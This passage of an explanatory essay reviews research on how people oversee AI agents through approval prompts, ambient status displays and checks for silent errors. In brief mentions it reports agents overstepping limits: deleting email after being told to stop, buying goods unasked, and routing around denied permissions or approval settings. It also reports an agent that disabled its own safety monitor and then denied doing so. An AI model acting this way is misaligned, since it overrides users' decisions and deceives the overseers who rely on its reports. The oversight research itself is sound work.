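The third group wrote their own rules in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, although "never" would have blocked those actions without needing their attention again. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked the fewest excessive actions of the three groups.

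It isn't clear why people who had written rules were more permissive, though perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the matter. The comparison is also a little weaker than it looks, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, to enlarge it. Participants in all three groups reported having a lot of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system lets through. That matters for Weiser and Brown's hope of keeping people "serene and in control", since a person can feel both while approving things they never asked for.

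Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88% agreed to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. The prompts described each action in plain language, unlike most that programmers see. This may be one reason participants did better than Anthropic's testers. The participants also had nothing else to do, answered at most 18 prompts, and saw excessive actions in more than a third of the proposals. An agent that rarely oversteps would give its user much less reason to expect trouble.

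### When asking is never the best choice

Horvitz's rule rests on the assumption that asking protects the user. In the earlier calendar example, where users answered accurately, asking was the best choice when the probability p that they wanted the action was between 0.20 and 0.93. Anthropic's experiment suggests a different assumption.

Suppose, as before, that a question costs the user 2, a wanted action is worth 10 and an unwanted one costs 30. Users approve every action they want, but they also wave through 86.4% of those they don't want, like the testers. The values of the two active choices are then:

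Asking: 10p − 0.864 × 30 × (1 − p) − 2

Acting without asking: 10p − 30 × (1 − p)

Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above about 0.78, and better than acting only when p is below about 0.51. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The software should do nothing when p is below 0.75 and act without asking when p is above 0.75.

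| Probability that the user wants it | Stay silent | Ask an attentive user | Ask a user who waves through 86.4% | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10.0 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8 |

At a probability of 0.50, asking the inattentive user is almost exactly as bad as acting without permission. The question prevents a few mistakes, but its drawbacks nearly cancel out that benefit.

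This is only an illustration, because the costs are invented and the 86.4% comes from dangerous commands in a coding study, not from appointments. With the 40.3% from the first group in Yan's experiment, asking would again be the best choice over a fairly wide range, from about 0.64 to 0.89. At these costs, asking can be the best choice only if users catch more than about 27% of the actions they don't want. Anthropic's testers caught less than that even at the start of their sessions.

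If the harm from an unwanted action is 300 instead of 30, the software should be about 97% sure that the user wants an action before taking it. Asking is still never the best choice if the user approves 86.4% of unwanted actions, because the user catches too few mistakes. Making prompts easier to answer would help more. With the harm at 30, asking would be worthwhile at probabilities close to 0.75 if the burden of answering were less than about 1. But designers who make approval quicker may also make it easier to approve without reading.

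Unlike a prompt, an automated check changes the threshold for acting. If the check stopped 89% of unwanted actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and never blocked a wanted one, the software could act whenever p was above 0.25. Real checks block some wanted actions, so the threshold would be higher.

The calculation also leaves out the user's right to decide and any need the company has for a record of consent. But a click from someone who hasn't read the prompt is weak evidence that they agreed to what followed.

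### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Some users seem to interrupt the agent when they want to step in, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

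Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight does not require approving every action, as long as people can intervene when it matters. Experienced users' approach resembles the way Weiser and Brown's driver keeps track of the engine.

Some of the rise may come from experienced users letting the agent do more work without approving each step. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because every prompt already gives them a chance to stop the agent. Suppose that people interrupt only in sessions where they approve everything automatically, and that all sessions have about the same number of turns. New users would then interrupt in about 25% of the turns in those sessions, and experienced users in about 22%. On those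 assumptions, experienced users are no more watchful than beginners and just have more unsupervised work to watch. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also describes the increase as small. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

Data from outside Anthropic shows similar rates of interruption, but the agent stopped to ask questions much less often than Anthropic had reported. In the coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic had found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and regarded these stops as an important part of oversight.

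Users in SWE-chat pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, so most of their objections came after the agent had responded. They reviewed the agent's results more than they watched it work, and errors in finished work can be hard to find.

Stepping in also requires the agent to be slow enough and the stop control to work. Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Yue was watching and stepped in early. Anthropic recommends this method, but it failed because typing "stop" did nothing.

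### Limits outside the conversation

If people can't be relied on to read hundreds of prompts, agents could ask about far fewer actions. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to make the estimate, and Claude could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask once in 125 actions on average. A rare prompt is easier to notice than a rare warning light, because the work stops until somebody answers it.

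The prompt should then describe what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt show whether the user can recover from the action. Yue would have learned more from a prompt that read "permanently delete 214 emails" than from the commands that scrolled past on her phone.

It should also be clear what a user is refusing. When a user denies permission, coding agents usually look for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, such as opening a private file, but if they objected to the goal, the agent seems to be ignoring them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked, which no list of forbidden commands would prevent.

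Users also need to know which actions will produce a prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that Claude's assistant, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an automatic reviewer decide instead, without telling the user. It once created an email draft this way. A draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting will assume nothing has happened if no prompt appears. Users of a system that is calm in Case's sense can make the same mistake.

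The most dependable limit on an agent is one that requires no attention from the user. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent had a dozen delivered to him for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list. Similarly, Yue could have given OpenClaw access that let it label messages but not delete them. It could still have lost her instruction during compaction, and it might have mislabeled hundreds of messages, but she could have removed the labels later without rushing to stop it.

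## Background agents checked now and then: the Calm Agent proposal and tests of error finding

In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues apply calm technology to agents that work without stopping for approval. They point out that a task may run for minutes or hours while the user, busy with something else, checks on it for only a few seconds at a time. Checking through a chat window takes longer and draws attention away from the user's main work, because the user has to find the conversation, read back to learn where things stand and type out any change.

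The proposal is for tasks that run alongside something more important, such as playing music while a person writes a paper. It has three principles:

1. The task should continue whether or not its window is open. If the agent needs information, it should keep the task as it is and show that it is waiting.
2. Brief interactions should stay brief. Someone who wants to pause the music should have a button for it, without writing a request or waiting for the software to generate a new screen.
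3. Users who return to a task should be able to see how it stands and what they can do next, without reading its full history.

### Delegate, Adjust and Check

Users deal with a task in three modes. They use Delegate to state or change a goal in words, Adjust to operate a control such as a volume slider, and Check to look at the task without giving instructions. If the agent asks for help, users respond through the same three modes.

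The software keeps a record of each task, which Jin and colleagues write as:

T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩

G is the goal, C the constraints, S the state the software can observe, A the available actions and H the history. Delegate can change the goal and constraints, Adjust uses one of the actions, and Check reads the state. The agent updates the state and history as it works.

Suppose the user asks for quiet music and later changes this to instrumental jazz. The goal and the displayed title change, but the pause and volume buttons stay where they were. This helps people who look only briefly, because they can reuse what they learned last time. If a button no longer works, the display should show this instead of giving the button a new meaning. If the agent can't establish the current state, the display should show that the state is uncertain.

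This lets the user decide when to look, as Weiser and Brown wanted. But Check reads the current state, and the evidence of a mistake is often in the history, such as something the agent did half an hour earlier. When an agent changes files, the history may be the only place where an error shows, though a person choosing music can safely ignore it.

### The Orvlet prototype

Jin and colleagues built a desktop program called Orvlet to illustrate the idea. It operates websites and other tools in the background and shows each task as a small pill at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and one main action. If nothing needs attention, the pills become semi-transparent after three seconds. They return to full opacity when the pointer reaches them, and hovering over one opens a card with more detail. A question from the agent appears at the edge of the screen without moving the user's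 cursor and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

In SEEV's terms, looking at a pill takes little effort, but a faded pill has very little salience. Users therefore have to remember to look, or rely on the software to detect a problem and show it.

The Orvlet examples are all low-stakes. Orvlet plays music, shows the time in Beijing and London beside a countdown to a break, looks up how many stars a GitHub project has, and compares Apple's share price with Tesla's. Someone who traded on a wrong price could lose money, but Orvlet doesn't buy, send or delete anything in these examples.

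*Calm Agent* is a position paper and reports no user study, so it can't show whether people notice what the pills display. It also leaves four problems open:

- A small display that shows only the most common controls may hide a rare but necessary decision.
- When several agents need help, grouping their requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent one.
- If a card appears before the agent has worked out the task, its buttons may not work yet, or may move just as the user reaches for them.
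- Software that learns from its user can draw the wrong conclusion. A person who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want fewer of them.

None of these directly concerns an error that the agent hasn't detected.

### The same pill during a music task and a file clean-up

Suppose a writer uses software like Orvlet for two tasks. The first is playing quiet music, and the pill reads "Music: playing". If the agent picks a loud track, the writer hears it within seconds and changes it. If the music stops while the pill still reads "playing", the writer notices the silence. The writer hardly needs the pill, because they can hear whether the task is going well.

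The second task is to remove duplicate photos from a folder. The agent assumes that two files with the same name are copies of the same picture. But the writer's camera restarted its numbering, so some files with the same name are different pictures. The pill shows "Photos: cleaning up" and, half an hour later, "Photos: done, 212 duplicates removed", which fades after three seconds.

| | Music | Photo clean-up |
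|---|---|---|
| Error | A loud track | Different pictures treated as duplicates |
| Status on the pill | "Playing" | "Done, 212 duplicates removed" |
| What the writer notices without the pill | The loud music | Nothing |
| Use of the pill's main action | Pausing stops the problem | Pausing helps only if the writer discovers the error during the clean-up |
| Cost | A few seconds of annoyance | Lost photos, unless the writer can recover them |

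The writer has no reason to object, unlike Summer Yue, who objected within a minute when her agent began deleting email. If the writer checked the pill five times during the clean-up, all five messages would be reassuring, which could encourage automation complacency.

A better card could show ten of the removed photos, chosen at random, each beside the photo the agent had kept. Two different pictures side by side are hard to mistake for duplicates. If 60 of the 212 removals were wrong, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them, but if only four were wrong, the chance would be about 18%. Because the sample can miss a small number of errors, the agent should also move the files to a trash folder instead of erasing them, so that the writer can recover a picture if they notice a week later that it is gone.

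The card would also need to draw on the files themselves, because a status display based only on the agent's report would repeat any errors in it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied this to the programmer, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

### Sidekick, a display that changes color

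*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a status display with an agent that made mistakes. The agent operates a computer by clicking and typing in ordinary programs. While it works in the background, separate software called Sidekick reports on it in a small window on top of the user's work, showing a screenshot, a one-sentence summary and a color.

A second AI model compares the screen before and after each action and judges whether the action had the intended result. The window is green during normal progress. It turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. Sidekick pauses the agent when the window turns red. When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick replays what the agent did and summarizes it in speech or text. The agent waits until the replay ends.

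Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while the agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to make two random errors in each column of 16 scores. Participants earned three points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one, which gave them good reason to check. They also did both tasks without an agent, and with two simpler displays: an ordinary chat window, and a chat window beside a small text summary that never changed color.

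| | No agent | Chat | Text summary | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | – | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent checking per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

With Sidekick, the spreadsheets contained about half as many errors, and participants did no worse at arithmetic. They didn't check significantly more often or for longer. Participants did clearly better on the spreadsheet task with Sidekick than with the chat window, but the difference in total score could be due to chance.

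The text summary did little better than the chat window at preventing errors. One participant said its unchanging color "made it seem everything was fine". Others found it impossible to read while calculating. A display can therefore be easy to ignore and also make people wrongly think they are keeping track.

Twenty-one participants said Sidekick's colors helped them see how the agent was doing and step in. But the colors probably don't explain the whole improvement. Under Sidekick's rule, one wrong score followed by correct ones would leave the window green, so the colors were better suited to showing that the agent was stuck. The replay may have helped people find individual wrong scores. The experiment tested all the features together, so it can't separate their effects.

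The conditions were also favorable for finding errors, since one score in eight was wrong and participants could compare the spreadsheet with a table of correct scores. The writer with the photos has no such table. A checker like Sidekick's would detect that each file had disappeared as planned, so the window would probably stay green.

### Making short waits useful

Orvlet and Sidekick make it easier to leave an agent alone. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make it worthwhile for users to stay during waits of up to a few minutes, which they call micro-waits.

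The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors, but this felt like wasted time, and many couldn't follow the agent's running record of its reasoning. Eleven sometimes switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and they could easily stay away longer than they intended.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It can read everything the agent does but can't change the agent's work. It lists decisions the agent made that the user's request left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. For example, while an agent builds a web page for planning a shared meal, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The user can ask about the formula, prepare a new request or ignore the comment.

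Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or small web programs, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute both times.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
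| Involvement in what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Sidecar follows the rule that a tool should offer information without demanding attention. Participants opened only 40% of its suggestions and felt free to ignore the rest. But it didn't reduce the effort the work took. Participants spent some of the extra effort thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and some working out how suggestions related to what the agent was doing. One participant felt caught in a "loop of thinking ahead" because a new suggestion appeared while they were still considering the last one.

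While the agent was still working, six people used Sidecar to find decisions they didn't want. One realized partway through that they wanted a different game from the one the agent was building. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared.

This is encouraging, but Pu and colleagues did not measure how many unwanted decisions people missed. Many participants looked at Sidecar more than at the agent's code, so they depended on a second AI model to choose which decisions to show. Five participants said the tool's novelty may have made them more engaged.

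In the photo example, Sidecar might have listed the agent's assumption that files with the same name are duplicates. Seeing this early could have let the writer save most of the photos. But few people would watch a half-hour clean-up, and one interviewee said that not every wait needs filling.

### Silent errors in code

A display can bring people back to an agent's work, but they still have to find any errors in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. Some of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others realized only afterward that they had not been checking. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

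In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't catch. In the last two it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and ask the agent about it. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

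Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Nine of 12 people (75%) fixed the easiest defect, in which the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. One of 12 (8%) fixed the hardest, in which the code was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room but also merged classes that were back to back.

Participants' confidence poorly predicted whether they had fixed the defect. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

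Most participants did try to check:

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Defects most often went unfixed because the checks were too general. In 23 tasks, participants did things like rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its code. They could find the refund error only by testing whether a charge and an equal refund totaled zero, or by reading the code. In five tasks, a test exposed the defect but the participant didn't realize it.

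People who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the code. Those who found the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect. Software that tries to detect inattentive reviewers may therefore have trouble, as Ford's driver monitoring did with the driver who kept glancing at the road.

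Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Visible failures were much harder to overlook because participants couldn't hand in their code until it passed the checks. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give a success rate for these failures to compare with the 39%.

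A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure.

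Participants improved more after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this, but they had also learned that some code they had approved was wrong, which the user of a background agent may never find out.

### Faster checking without better checking

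People might find more errors if the agent's work were easier to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent browses the web and leaves a record of text and screenshots.

The first study tested the existing record. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, though the cart on the website held only two.

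The second study compared three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

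For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met it. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
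| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The numbers of wrong answers caught are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface helped people catch errors faster, but not more of them. The two extra correct judgments came from people accepting right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it than before.

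The study had only 12 participants, so its results are imprecise, and a larger study might find some improvement. Participants could also use a web browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar than they would be in ordinary use.

The green check marks could be one reason for the extra confidence. The researchers created the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a check mark.

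The list of assumptions seems more promising. It shows users what to question, and participants in the second study used it to find errors. For the photo clean-up, "files with the same name are duplicates" would be much more useful than a check mark beside "duplicates removed". But the list helps only if it includes the assumption that matters, and two participants in the third study worried that a very short list had left something out.

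### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, observing biologists and computer scientists who were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterward, monitoring it during the work and steering it beforehand.

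An audit that checks only the result can miss mistakes. In one case, the team gave an agent data on how fruit flies moved while a light turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group. Instead it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the team's automatic test. The team found the mistake only by checking how the agent had reached the answer.

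An audit like this comes too late to prevent harm, and there may be too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

For monitoring, the lead researcher, Ryo, showed them a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. As with the engine noise, someone who knows the pattern can spot a fault immediately.

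The graph can also fail to show an error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the program will still run normally and the graph will still look right. The team also reviewed the agents' work after each run instead of watching it live, so the case suggests what a useful signal might look like but doesn't show that people could act on it in time.

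Steering avoids some of these problems by setting limits and giving directions before the agent starts. The team debated how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of the result, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

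The team had a special reason to avoid long prompts, because a prompt that supplied the method would no longer test whether the agent could find it. Ordinary users don't have this concern, but to write such a prompt they have to know the method, take the time to write it down, and anticipate the mistake. The writer could have told the agent to compare the pictures instead of the file names only if they had remembered that the camera restarted its numbering.

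Passi and Singh argue that users can't review agents' work alone. They say organizations that use agents should give people the time, training and authority to do it, and developers should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. But participants using Grunde-McLaughlin's final interface, which already linked each requirement to the agent's record, still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers.
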